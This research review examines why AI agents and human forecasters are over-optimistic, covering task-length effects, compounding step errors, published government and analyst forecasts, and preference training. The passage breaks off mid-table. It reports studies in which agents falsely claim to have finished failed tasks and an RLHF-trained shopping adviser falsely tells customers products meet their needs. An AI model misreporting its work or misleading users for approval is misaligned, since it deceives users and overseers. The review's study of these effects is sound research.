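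Most of the OpenAI models became modestly better at telling success from failure. The measure is the chance that a model gives a higher estimate to a task it will complete than to one it will fail, where 50 per cent is no better than guessing. The Sonnet models improved at first, then fell below where they had started. They quickly became confident about the tasks they would complete, but they also gradually became more confident about the tasks they would fail. A model can improve on this measure and remain just as optimistic, because the measure depends only on the order of the estimates, which adding 20 points to every estimate would not change.

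Two newer studies found that models became less optimistic as they worked. In *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), five open models answered difficult questions, mostly by searching the web. Their average confidence was 77 per cent halfway through and 65 per cent at the end, but only 31 per cent of the runs succeeded.

*EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, on 100 tasks in simulated homes and offices. Before starting, the models generally predicted that they would meet nearly all of a task's requirements. They lowered their forecasts as they worked, but the forecasts were still too optimistic at the end. The simulator interfered with about half of the runs, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding, so an initial forecast that did not allow for interference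 would have been too high.

If models are more optimistic further ahead, their optimism should fade as they near the end of a task. In Li and colleagues' study it did, but only partly: the models were 46 points too optimistic halfway through and still 34 points too optimistic at the end, when no steps remained. Most of the error therefore came from failing to recognise a wrong answer rather than from misjudging the future.

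*EmbodiedMonitor* similarly found that the models overestimated how much they had already done, by 11 to 22 points in the later stages of a task. Some counted eating an aubergine as progress on an instruction to eat bread.

### How small errors per step add up

Optimism about single steps can produce much greater optimism about a long task. Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p. The chance of finishing is then pⁿ. An agent that believes each step's probability of success is q, and multiplies correctly, will forecast qⁿ.

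Let p be 0.97 and q be 0.99, so that the agent is only two points too optimistic about each step.

| Steps | True chance of success | Believed chance | Gap in points | Believed ÷ true chance of success | True ÷ believed chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 99% | 2 | 1.02 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 74% | 90% | 17 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 50 | 22% | 61% | 39 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| 200 | 0.2% | 13% | 13 | 59 | 1.2 |

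The gap in percentage points grows at first and then shrinks, because both chances eventually approach zero. It is widest when

n = ln(ln p / ln q) / ln(q/p) ≈ 54

The optimism slope is therefore about +31 points per tenfold increase in task length between 10 and 50 steps and about −42 points between 50 and 200, even though the agent has the same mistaken belief throughout.

The two ratios also give different results. As tasks get longer, the ratio of believed to true chance of success keeps growing, but the ratio of true to believed chance of failure shrinks from the first step onwards. A study could truthfully report that optimism rises with task length, falls with it, or rises and then falls, depending on how it measures optimism.

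The gap in percentage points between an agent's predicted and actual success rates matters most when deciding whether one attempt is worth paying for, and at 200 steps that gap is modest. The ratio between the two rates matters more to someone who plans to keep trying until an attempt succeeds. At 200 steps, the agent's forecast implies an average of seven or eight attempts, but it would actually need about 440.

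### Do the chances really multiply?

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) start from the same formula and then test its assumptions. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and asked them to keep a running total as more words arrived. The models didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge, so any failure came from carrying out the steps. When it couldn't reason before answering, Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first step, but its chance of having made no mistakes fell below half within 15 turns.

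The chance of an error also rose as the task went on, partly because the text grew longer and partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. The researchers showed the second effect by planting errors in the history. This effect matters only in tasks where an agent could still recover from a mistake, because otherwise the first mistake has already made the task fail.

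Reasoning models largely changed this result. Versions of Qwen3 that reasoned before answering were not affected by planted errors. When models had to add up a whole list in one go, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet. If GPT-5's error rate was constant, it made about one error in every 10,000 steps. If an equally reliable agent estimated its error rate at a third of the true one, it would overestimate its chance of finishing most on tasks of around 16,000 such easy steps. On shorter tasks, the overestimate in percentage points would grow with length.

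Models that reason can still be less reliable on a step in a long task than in a short one. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) had Qwen3-8B work through chains of simple arithmetic with reasoning switched on. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps was 31.5 percentage points lower when the task had 96 steps than when it had 48. Much of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt.

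An agent could therefore be too optimistic about a long task even if it knew exactly how well it did on short ones. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 87 per cent of its 24-step runs. Squaring that rate predicts 76 per cent success over 48 steps, but the true figure was at most 72 per cent, because only 72 per cent of the 48-step runs had the first half right. These are small models, and the shortfall may be smaller for larger ones.

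Multiplying success rates can also make a forecast too pessimistic. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy, with a 99.9 per cent chance of success per step, and half are hard, with a 90 per cent chance. The agent completes 67 per cent of ten-step tasks. Raising that figure to the fifth power predicts 13 per cent for fifty-step tasks, but the agent completes 48 per cent because it finishes nearly all the easy ones.

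Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that agents' lower success on longer research and engineering tasks could be explained by a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. Under that hypothesis, an agent that completes half of the one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of the two-hour ones. Ord later withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, concluding that the risk of failure falls as a task proceeds. Zhao shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks could make the risk appear to fall in this way, even if it stays constant or rises within each task.

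The formula is also less accurate when agents recover from errors. If 3 per cent of steps go wrong but the agent repairs two thirds of those errors, only 1 per cent of steps do lasting damage, and the agent in the table that believed 0.99 would be exactly right. Li and colleagues found that models often abandon unpromising searches and try others. On one set of web questions, models did so in 87 per cent of runs, an average of 8.5 times per run. A failed search does little harm, but a coding agent that damages a file may have to undo the damage before it can continue.

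Finally, an agent may not multiply together its chances of success at each step. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) had four open models work through derivations and asked how confident they were in the current step and in the whole derivation so far. The two answers were almost the same, and confidence in the whole derivation did not fall as the number of steps grew.

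An agent that forecast long tasks this way would be very optimistic even if it judged each step perfectly. If its true chance of success were 97 per cent per step, it would forecast 97 per cent for a task of any length. That forecast would be 23 points too high at ten steps, 75 at fifty and 97 at two hundred, and the gap would keep growing with length. Whether the gap eventually shrinks therefore depends on how agents make their forecasts, and the derivation study covered completed work, not future work.

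### Longer tasks or harder tasks?

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, come closest to comparing advance forecasts on short and long tasks, although their two benchmarks differ in difficulty and not specifically in length. They asked three open models to estimate their chance of completing tasks that involve typing commands into a computer. The last two columns are calculated from the published success rates and gaps.

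| Model and benchmark | Actual success | Gap in points | Believed ÷ true chance of success | True ÷ believed chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2, easier | 72.8% | 13 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| GLM-5.2, harder | 62.3% | 15 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Tmax-9B, easier | 55.1% | 22 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Tmax-9B, harder | 31.5% | 24 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, easier | 42.0% | 38 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, harder | 21.6% | 41 | 2.9 | 2.1 |

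All three models lowered their forecasts for the harder benchmark by nearly as much as their success rates fell. Tmax-9B's success rate dropped by about 24 points and its forecast by about 22. The small increase in the gap between forecast and success rate is therefore weak evidence of growing optimism. As before, whether optimism rose or fell depends on the scale. The two smaller models were clearly more optimistic on the harder tasks when measured by successes, but all three were less optimistic when measured by failures.

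Models can become more optimistic when a task gets harder, even if it has no more steps. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) varied how precise an answer had to be on one set of questions, and found that models overestimated their accuracy more as the requirement became stricter. *Blind Spots* cannot separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of the number of steps. Long tasks are often hard for reasons other than their length, so a study of length would need to add steps without making each one harder.

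Some evidence suggests the opposite. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that report finishing a task when they have not. In a test using everyday apps, agents designed to signal completion falsely reported success in 75.8 per cent of their failures. False reports were more common on easier tasks, where agents tended to declare success after only a brief look around.

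Agents may lack information about which tasks are difficult for them. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents overestimated their own scores on long, specialised tasks, but did so less when they received more information about the task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes a predictor that uses only what is known about a software problem before work begins, and ranks a success above a failure 84 per cent of the time. On a different benchmark, the forecasts that Kaddour and colleagues' agents made before starting did this 53 to 64 per cent of the time. The predictor had the advantage of training on the results of earlier attempts.

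Training on such results also improves the agents' own forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small agent in a simulated household for stating probabilities that matched how its attempts turned out. The average gap between its stated confidence and its success rate fell from 42 points to under 12, and the agent succeeded no less often than before. It mainly learned to recognise, from the first step, which tasks it would fail.

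### Optimism about oneself and optimism about the world

An agent can overestimate its own success without being optimistic in general. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents mostly overestimate how long their work will take, which is pessimistic. General optimism would not easily explain both errors. Ignorance of their own abilities could, since a model that doesn't know how fast or reliable it is can underestimate its speed and overestimate its reliability.

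Agents can also overestimate the chance that another agent's work is correct. Kaddour and colleagues had models review each other's patches in a small test with 25 tasks. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches a 74 per cent chance of being correct and Gemini's 51 per cent, so it seemed to favour its own work. Gemini did the opposite, giving its own patches 72 per cent and GPT's 91 per cent. All four estimates were too high, which suggests that both models had trouble finding faults in plausible code, whichever model wrote it.

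A yes-lean may also contribute, because these studies asked only for the chance of success, but it is unlikely to explain most of the error. Kaddour and colleagues' agents were 35 to 77 points too optimistic before they started, while the strongest yes-lean in OptimismBench, which tested different models, was about eight points.

An agent's success can also be bad for other people. Barkan and colleagues give the example of an agent told to carry out a cyberattack. If it overestimates its chance of breaking in, its forecast is too optimistic about its own ability but too pessimistic from the victim's point of view.

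## Do models learn optimism from the forecasts people publish?

In some fields, people's published forecasts become more optimistic the further ahead they extend, so a language model that imitates them could learn the same pattern. There is little direct evidence that this happens. The closest evidence comes from *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026), where one model approved weak research proposals about as often before instruction tuning as after it. But the model was judging the proposals' quality rather than making forecasts.

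### How training text could make a model optimistic

A base model given the words "By 2030 the company expects sales to" will probably continue with a word like "grow", because such sentences in annual reports and press releases tend to end that way. Pre-training rewards the model for matching what people wrote, whether or not their forecasts came true.

The training text also contains outcomes, which could correct a model's optimism. But a forecast and its outcome usually appear in separate documents, years apart, and a model can learn to predict both documents well without comparing them. Text that compares them, such as the Office for Budget Responsibility's evaluations of its own forecasts, would teach a model more directly how forecasts differ from outcomes. There is probably much less of this text, because organisations can use hopeful projections to sell their plans but have less to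 gain from reviewing old ones, which mostly helps their critics.

For long-range forecasts, the outcome may not be in the text at all. Suppose the amount of text that people publish doubles every five years, so that most of it is recent. The share of h-year forecasts whose outcomes fall before the training text ends is then 2^(−h/5). Suppose also that published forecasts are ten points too hopeful at every horizon, and that the model corrects for this only to the extent that it has read reviews. If people review a share r of the known outcomes, the model's remaining optimism in points is

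10 × (1 − r × 2^(−h/5))

| Horizon | Forecasts with an outcome in the text | Optimism if people review every outcome | Optimism if people review a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 87% | 1.3 points | 9.1 points |
| 3 years | 66% | 3.4 points | 9.3 points |
| 10 years | 25% | 7.5 points | 9.8 points |
| 30 years | 2% | 9.8 points | 10.0 points |

With thorough reviewing, the model's optimism rises by about 6 points between one and ten years, even though the human forecasters are no more hopeful about the distant future than about next year. With little reviewing, the model is very optimistic at every horizon, and the rise is only 0.6 points. A shortage of reviews can therefore explain why a model is optimistic, but not why its optimism would grow with the horizon. That would require either that reviews be common for short-range forecasts and rare for long-range ones, or that the published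 forecasts become more hopeful at longer horizons.

### Government forecasts

Official economic forecasts become more optimistic the further ahead they reach. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared governments' forecasts with outcomes in 33 countries, 26 of them European.

| Horizon | Average signed error, economic growth | Average signed error, budget balance |
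|---|---|---|
| 1 year | +0.4 points | +0.2% of GDP |
| 2 years | +1.1 points | +0.8% of GDP |
| 3 years | +1.8 points | +1.5% of GDP |

Between one and three years, the optimism slopes are about +2.9 points for growth and +2.7 per cent of GDP for the budget. Frankel points out that even the best possible forecasts would have larger errors further ahead. But those errors would still average near zero at every horizon.

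Fewer countries publish forecasts three years ahead than one year ahead, which could distort the comparison, but the budget forecasts also became more optimistic with distance within most individual countries. A bigger concern is that the data come mostly from 1999 to 2011, a period that includes the recession of 2008–09. Governments forecasting 2009 had no sign of the recession in 2006 but plenty by late 2008, so the recession probably makes optimism appear to increase more with distance than it would in a calmer period.

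Some of the optimism has a political motive. If the forecast shows the deficit disappearing, the government has no need to raise taxes or cut spending. American and British forecasts of the budget three years ahead were too optimistic by around 3 per cent of GDP. That was about the size of the two countries' average deficits, so on average their governments kept predicting that the deficit would vanish. Euro countries, whose rules limit deficits to 3 per cent of GDP, were more optimistic than other countries. According to *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, a follow-up to Frankel's study, most euro countries above the limit predicted every year that they would get back under it, until the crisis of 2010 and sometimes even then.

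Chile's forecasts were not overly optimistic, which Frankel credits to institutions that protect its forecasters from politicians. Its growth forecasts one year ahead were 0.8 percentage points too low. Budget forecasts in Canada, New Zealand and South Africa were also too pessimistic.

A language model has no deficit to justify, but it could still learn the bias from published forecasts. If it did, its errors should follow the same pattern across countries, with a large optimistic bias for the United States and none for Chile. A model with a general bias toward good outcomes would be too optimistic about Chile as well.

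Forecasts can also change the outcome, which makes their errors harder to learn from text. In 2001 the White House projected budget surpluses of nearly $5 trillion over ten years. The projection helped it persuade Congress to cut taxes and raise spending, and the ten-year outlook soon swung to a deficit of $5 trillion. A reader who sees only the two figures can't tell how much of the gap came from forecasting error and how much from the policies the forecast helped bring about.

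### Company earnings

Financial analysts show the same pattern in a much larger sample. *Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023) studied forecasts of American companies' earnings per share from 1986 to 2019, with more than a million observations at each horizon. The last column is calculated from the published averages.

| Horizon | Average forecast | Average outcome | Signed error | Error as a share of the outcome |
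|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | $0.319 | $0.291 | +$0.028 | 10% |
| 2 quarters | $0.376 | $0.323 | +$0.053 | 16% |
| 3 quarters | $0.413 | $0.341 | +$0.072 | 21% |
| 1 year | $1.320 | $1.167 | +$0.154 | 13% |
| 2 years | $1.771 | $1.387 | +$0.384 | 28% |

The first three rows are forecasts of a single quarter's earnings and the last two are forecasts of a full year's, so the dollar errors are comparable only within each group. In both groups the error grows as forecasts look further ahead, and between one and two years it more than doubles, even as a share of earnings. The one-year error is a smaller share of earnings than the three-quarter error, probably because analysts keep updating their annual forecast as the company reports each quarter.

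Analysts may also bias the written record by staying silent. Van Binsbergen and colleagues cite Anna Scherbina's finding that earnings tend to disappoint when more analysts have stopped revising their forecasts, which suggests that some analysts with bad news prefer not to publish it. A model can learn only from the more optimistic forecasts that remain.

Still, a program can learn from biased forecasts without copying the bias. The researchers trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict earnings from the analysts' forecasts, company accounts and economic data. Its average error was statistically indistinguishable from zero at every horizon. Its two-year forecasts were on average 0.4 cents a share too low, while the analysts' were 38.4 cents too high.

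The random forest had an advantage over a language model because it was trained to predict outcomes, on data that matched every forecast to its outcome. A language model's pre-training text contains many of the same numbers, but the model is rewarded equally for predicting an analyst's hopeful forecast and the disappointing result. Its answer to a question about next year's earnings may therefore depend on whether the question looks more like the start of an analyst's note or of a results announcement.

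### Forecasts of AI progress

Published forecasts are not too optimistic in every field. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of recent forecasts of AI progress and found that most were too low. He concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts also underestimated it, but by less.

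| Forecast | Whose | Expected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics | Todd's | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd's | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters' | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
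| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters' | $90bn by the end of 2026 | $100bn by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters' | 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers' | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last row comes from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024. They expected to wait about 30 years, but the wait was 21 months, which is a signed error of about −2.8 on the logarithmic scale for durations. By the usual convention that finishing sooner is better, the researchers were extremely pessimistic, although people who fear the technology would not call faster progress better.

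A single acceleration in AI progress made nearly all of these forecasts too low, so they are not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 it was unclear whether the previous year's faster trend would continue, and that his own forecasts were often halfway between it and the slower trend. Forecasters were also right about some things, such as AI having little effect so far on employment and the size of the economy. The review therefore shows that people can be far too pessimistic when they forecast technology, but not that they usually are.

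Company leaders were the main exception. Todd judges that events they expected within six months took six to 18 months, so they were slightly too optimistic about timing. The direction of a model's bias could therefore depend on whose forecasts are most common in its training text. If press releases and interviews with executives outnumber expert surveys, a model could be too optimistic about AI even though most forecasters in the review were too pessimistic.

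A model that imitates the experts should underestimate progress in AI and overestimate growth in official budgets, whereas a model that raters have rewarded for being upbeat should be too hopeful about both.

### Approving weak research proposals

Ho and colleagues tested whether models can distinguish sound research plans from weak ones before anyone runs the experiments. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, between 2022 and 2026. They kept papers whose reviewers broadly agreed on the soundness of the methods and dropped those with middling scores. That left 641 sound proposals and 458 weak ones.

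A model extracted the hypothesis and planned experiments from each paper and left out the results. The researchers checked the extracted claims against the original paper. They then asked 12 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to explain their reasoning and classify each proposal as high or low in soundness. In a second, stricter prompt, they told the models to answer "low" unless the proposal was clearly strong.

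The last three rows of this table are calculated from the published averages.

| | Standard prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Weak proposals approved | 74.0% | 19.9% |
| Good proposals approved | 91.8% | 36.2% |
| All proposals approved | 84% | 29% |
| Proposals that were good | 58% | 58% |
| Signed error | +26 points | −29 points |

Switching from the standard prompt to a strict one turned the models' strong optimism into equally strong pessimism, except in Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.4 caught the most weak proposals under the standard prompt, 64.6 per cent, but rejected every proposal, good or weak, under the strict one. The strict prompt raised the share of weak proposals that Claude Opus 4.6 caught from 28 to 72 per cent, and it still recognised two thirds of the good ones.

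The reviewers had seen the full papers, including results that the models were not given. To check whether this mattered, Ho and colleagues asked 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the same information as the models. The models still approved 64.8 per cent of the proposals that the researchers judged weak. The published scores imply that the researchers considered only about 26 per cent of the 327 sound, whereas the models approved about 72 per cent. But only one researcher judged each proposal, and some of the researchers may have been too harsh.

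Memory of the papers is unlikely to explain why the models approved weak proposals. Models whose training ended before the 2026 submissions approved 77 per cent of that year's weak proposals, slightly more than the 74 per cent they approved over all years. The models also did not ignore the proposals' content. When the researchers put datasets and measures from an unrelated field into 100 good proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77 per cent to 1 per cent.

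The models sometimes identified subtler flaws but approved the proposal anyway. One plan for processing speech was meant to be more efficient but included no measurement of efficiency. GPT-5.4 identified this omission and still rated the plan highly. Ho and colleagues suspect that familiar datasets and comparisons affect the models' ratings more than gaps in testing the main claim.

A high rate of false approvals does not always mean optimism. A judge who could not tell the proposals apart, but knew that 58 per cent were good, would be right most often by approving all of them, including every weak one. The models did not know the share of good proposals, but any model that assumed it was above half had a reason to approve in doubtful cases. Asking for the probability that a proposal is good would avoid this problem, because the judge could then answer 58 per cent each time.

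### The same model before and after instruction tuning

If preference training caused the leniency, a base model should be stricter than its tuned version. Ho and colleagues compared the two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B. Under the standard prompt, the base model caught 19.0 per cent of weak proposals and the tuned model caught 19.2 per cent. The researchers conclude that instruction tuning is unlikely to be the only cause and that a remedy may have to come during or before pre-training.

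Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, can separate how well a judge tells good from weak from how readily the judge approves. Imagine that each proposal gives the model an impression of quality. The impressions of good and weak proposals form two bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the averages of the two curves are a distance d apart. The model approves anything above a threshold c, measured from the midpoint between the averages. If G is the share of good proposals that the model approves and W the share of weak ones, then

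d = z(G) − z(W)

c = −[z(G) + z(W)]/2

where z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A larger d means better judgement, and a lower c means more lenient judgement. The last two columns below follow from the published percentages.

| Qwen3.5-35B | Weak proposals caught | Good proposals approved | d | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, standard prompt | 19.0% | 92.5% | 0.56 | −1.16 |
| Tuned, standard prompt | 19.2% | 92.8% | 0.59 | −1.17 |
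| Base, strict prompt | 98.7% | 3.4% | 0.40 | +2.03 |
| Tuned, strict prompt | 89.3% | 17.2% | 0.30 | +1.09 |

Under the standard prompt, the two versions are almost identical in both judgement and leniency. Much of their false approval comes from poor judgement. For a judge with a d of 0.56 who knows that 58 per cent of proposals are good, the most accurate threshold is

c = ln(0.42/0.58)/0.56 ≈ −0.6

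That judge would approve about 63 per cent of the weak proposals. The base model approved 81 per cent, so only the 18-point difference looks like excessive leniency.

The strict prompt moved the base model's threshold by 3.2 standard deviations and the tuned model's by 2.3. Both shifts are several times larger than the distance between good and weak proposals, so the wording of the instructions affected the verdict far more than the quality of the research did. It is hard to call the models' leniency a fixed belief about research, whichever stage of training it came from, because one sentence of instructions can reverse it.

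Under the strict prompt, the tuned model approved about 14 per cent of all proposals and the base model under 3 per cent. The preference-training explanation would predict the tuned model's higher approval rate. However, that rate was also closer to the true share of good proposals, so in this case the training made the model more accurate on average.

The comparison is also too small to rule out a modest effect from tuning. With 458 weak proposals, the difference of 0.2 percentage points has a margin of error of up to five points in either direction. The result also covers only one model family, and in OptimismBench, the difference between chat models and their base versions went in opposite directions in different families.

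The base model's training data is also unclear. If Alibaba mixed instructions into the later part of pre-training, as the Olmo 3 team did, a Qwen base model could have learned some of its leniency from examples of helpful answers rather than from ordinary text. Repeating the test on the intermediate versions of Olmo 3 would show when the leniency appears.

Larger models in the same family were more lenient. Ho and colleagues found that the version with 2 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) caught 31.0 per cent of weak proposals, while the version with 35 billion caught 19.2 per cent. But the smaller model hardly distinguished good proposals from weak ones, approving 72 per cent of the good and 69 per cent of the weak. The larger model may have learned from research papers what a respectable proposal looks like, without learning what reviewers object to. That would be a pretraining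 effect, but from the style of research papers rather than from hopeful projections.

The test cannot measure whether models become more optimistic further ahead, because soundness depends on the plan as it stands and the proposals have no forecast horizon. A sound experiment may still fail, so a model that recognises sound methods could be far too hopeful about the results.

### Models that have read only old text

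A model whose training text stops in 1930 can forecast the rest of the twentieth century, and researchers can measure its errors immediately. It also avoids the problem that ordinary models tested on past events may have learned the outcomes in training.

Developers' stated cutoff dates do not solve that problem. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that a model's knowledge may extend a few months beyond the stated date, and that preference data collected later can add a little more. Such leaks could make optimism appear to grow with the forecast horizon when it doesn't. Suppose a model is ten points too optimistic at every horizon but has read about the first three months after its stated cutoff. If it remembers those outcomes, its error is near zero at 30 days and still ten points at 180 days, so its optimism appears to rise by about 13 points for each tenfold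 increase in horizon.

A model can gain a lot from having read about the period it forecasts. In *NoLBERT Calls It*, Vatsal (2026) predicted which words executives would say on calls with investors, using a model whose original training text ran from 1976 to 1995. Tests on years the models had already read about exaggerated a modern counterpart's performance 5.5 times as much as the older-text model's. The main forecasts cannot show optimism, because Vatsal scored them with Brier scores, which ignore the direction of errors, and because an executive saying a particular word is neither good nor bad.

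Several families of models now have fixed cutoffs. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, lists most of the families in this table.

| Models | Training text ends | Longest horizon with a known outcome in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 113 years |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, in several versions | 113 years |
| Talkie | 1930 | 96 years |
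| ChronoGPT | 1999 to 2024, one version a year | 27 years |
| TiMaGPT | 2011 to 2022, one version a year | 15 years |

The yearly versions of ChronoGPT are especially suitable for measuring the optimism slope. A researcher could ask the 2000, 2010 and 2019 versions to forecast the same 2020 outcome. Differences between their errors would reflect how far ahead each version was forecasting, as well as any differences in training. The researcher could also compare each version's forecasts with those economists published in the same year. If the models learned their optimism from published forecasts, the two sets of errors should rise and fall together.

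Tests of the largest historical models have so far measured something else. For Talkie, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from a New York Times feature and calculated how surprising the model found each one. The measure is

−log₂(probability of the description) / length in bytes

Surprise rose after 1930, particularly for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This shows that the distant future was less predictable to the model, but not whether it turned out better or worse than the model's text implied, because the end of a war and the start of one could be equally surprising. Levine and colleagues say they are still developing tests of how forecasting gets worse at longer horizons.

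TypewriterLM's tests also don't show whether a model leans optimistic or pessimistic. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) measured models' surprise at 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The historical models' surprise was higher for events after their cutoffs, while a modern model's surprise stayed fairly flat. A second test measured what the models could recall about the events, which helps to detect leaks.

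Researchers could use the same lists to test for optimism or pessimism by sorting the events into good and bad. If bad events became more surprising than good ones after the cutoff, and the gap widened over the years, that would suggest growing optimism. They would have to allow for how rare each kind of event was, and for vocabulary, because a description that mentions a transistor will be surprising to a model with a 1930 cutoff whatever it predicts about the future.

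The only evidence of a lean towards optimism or pessimism is anecdotal. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks...* reports that Talkie predicted a second world war was unlikely, which is far too hopeful. Talkie also described 2026 as a world of steamships, railways and penny novels, which greatly underestimates technology. Both answers are what one might expect from a model that repeats the opinions of 1930, but they err in opposite directions. Two answers cannot establish an average, and even a well-calibrated forecaster would look too hopeful if an unlikely war then happened.

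These models also have practical weaknesses. Luo and colleagues note that Talkie correctly identified the American president of 1936, so its training data must have included some later text. They also warn that the usual post-training methods bring in modern attitudes, because modern models help write or judge the examples. To limit this, they tuned TypewriterLM on answers that use almost no words beyond those in its historical sources. The base versions are safer for testing the pretraining explanation.

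Historical models are also much less capable than current ones. On HellaSwag, a test of picking the most plausible continuation of a passage, TypewriterLM scored 36.1 per cent and Talkie 49.8, compared with 65.9 for a small modern Qwen model. The historical models' forecasts are therefore likely to be noisy, so a fair test would need to include questions about unlikely disasters as well as unlikely successes.

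Even a clear result from models with different training cutoffs would leave the cause uncertain, because text from 1930 differs from text from 2020 in many ways besides its forecasts. To isolate the effect of published optimism, researchers would need to train copies of the same model on text that differs only in how optimistic its forecasts are.

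## Does preference training make forecasts more upbeat?

Preference training can make a model sound more cheerful and state more confidence, but no published study appears to have shown that it raises the probabilities a model gives to good outcomes. The best supporting evidence comes from simulated shopping advice, where models learned to exaggerate if raters judged the advice before learning how the purchase turned out. Comparisons of base models with their chat versions are harder to interpret because they measure how much a model leans towards answering "yes", and the results go in opposite directions in different model families.

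### How preference training changes answers

The reward model learns to give each answer a score, r, that predicts which of two answers raters will choose. In the widely used Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If raters choose an upbeat answer over a sober one 62 per cent of the time, the upbeat answer's score is about 0.5 higher.

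The language model then learns to give high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the ideal result of this training:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / k)

A small k lets the model move a long way from its starting point, and a large k keeps it close.

Strong training can greatly amplify a mild preference among raters. Suppose that before training a model is equally likely to give the upbeat answer and the sober one, and that k is 0.25. Training multiplies the odds of the upbeat answer by e^(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4, so the model then gives it 88 per cent of the time and the sober answer 12 per cent. With weaker training, at a k of 1, the split would be 62 to 38, the same as among the raters.

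The starting point matters too. If the model gives the upbeat answer only 1 per cent of the time before training, the same reward raises that to about 7 per cent. Preference training amplifies answers that the model already gives, so it would have more effect on a base model that had already picked up hopeful projections from its training text. (Real training only approximates the formula.)

### Why long-range forecasts might be affected more

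Raters can check a forecast for next week against market prices or other forecasts, but they have far fewer ways to check one for 2035. An upbeat tone may therefore raise ratings more for long-range forecasts, and training on those ratings would make a model's forecasts more optimistic further ahead. No published study appears to have tested this hypothesis at several horizons.

Suppose a model chooses between an accurate forecast and an upbeat one that is 20 percentage points too high. Before preference training, it picks each half the time, so its average error is +10 points. Raters like the upbeat tone, which adds 0.5 to the reward. Accuracy adds 0.6 × s, where s runs from 0 (raters cannot judge accuracy at all) to 1 (they can judge it fully). With k at 0.25, training has these effects.

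| How well raters can judge accuracy (s) | Reward advantage of the upbeat forecast | Upbeat forecasts after training | Average signed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.1 | 40% | +8 points |
| 0.5 | +0.2 | 69% | +14 points |
| 0 | +0.5 | 88% | +18 points |

If s were 1 for forecasts a week ahead and 0 for forecasts ten years ahead, optimism would rise by about 3.5 points for each tenfold increase in horizon. In this example, raters like the upbeat tone equally at every horizon, and only their ability to judge accuracy changes.

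In practice, the difference may be much smaller. Raters usually judge an answer soon after reading it, when next week's outcome is as unknown as the outcome in 2035. They may also distrust bold claims about the distant future and reward caution.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested part of this idea by changing when raters gave their ratings. They trained small Llama models to advise customers, mainly on shopping. Only the adviser could see each product's features. A larger language model played the customer, decided what to buy and rated the conversation. It gave its rating straight after the decision in one version, and after learning whether the product met its needs in the other.

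With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the actual value of the purchases to the customer fell. One adviser claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer needed, when neither did. The adviser trained on later ratings said that none of them had it. Exaggeration was lowest when raters saw the full outcome rather than only part of it, as we would expect from the horizon hypothesis.

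Liang and colleagues then had 200 people shop with the finished advisers. Participants rated their satisfaction from 1 to 5 both before and after learning whether the product met their needs.

| | Adviser trained on immediate ratings | Adviser trained on later ratings |
|---|---|---|
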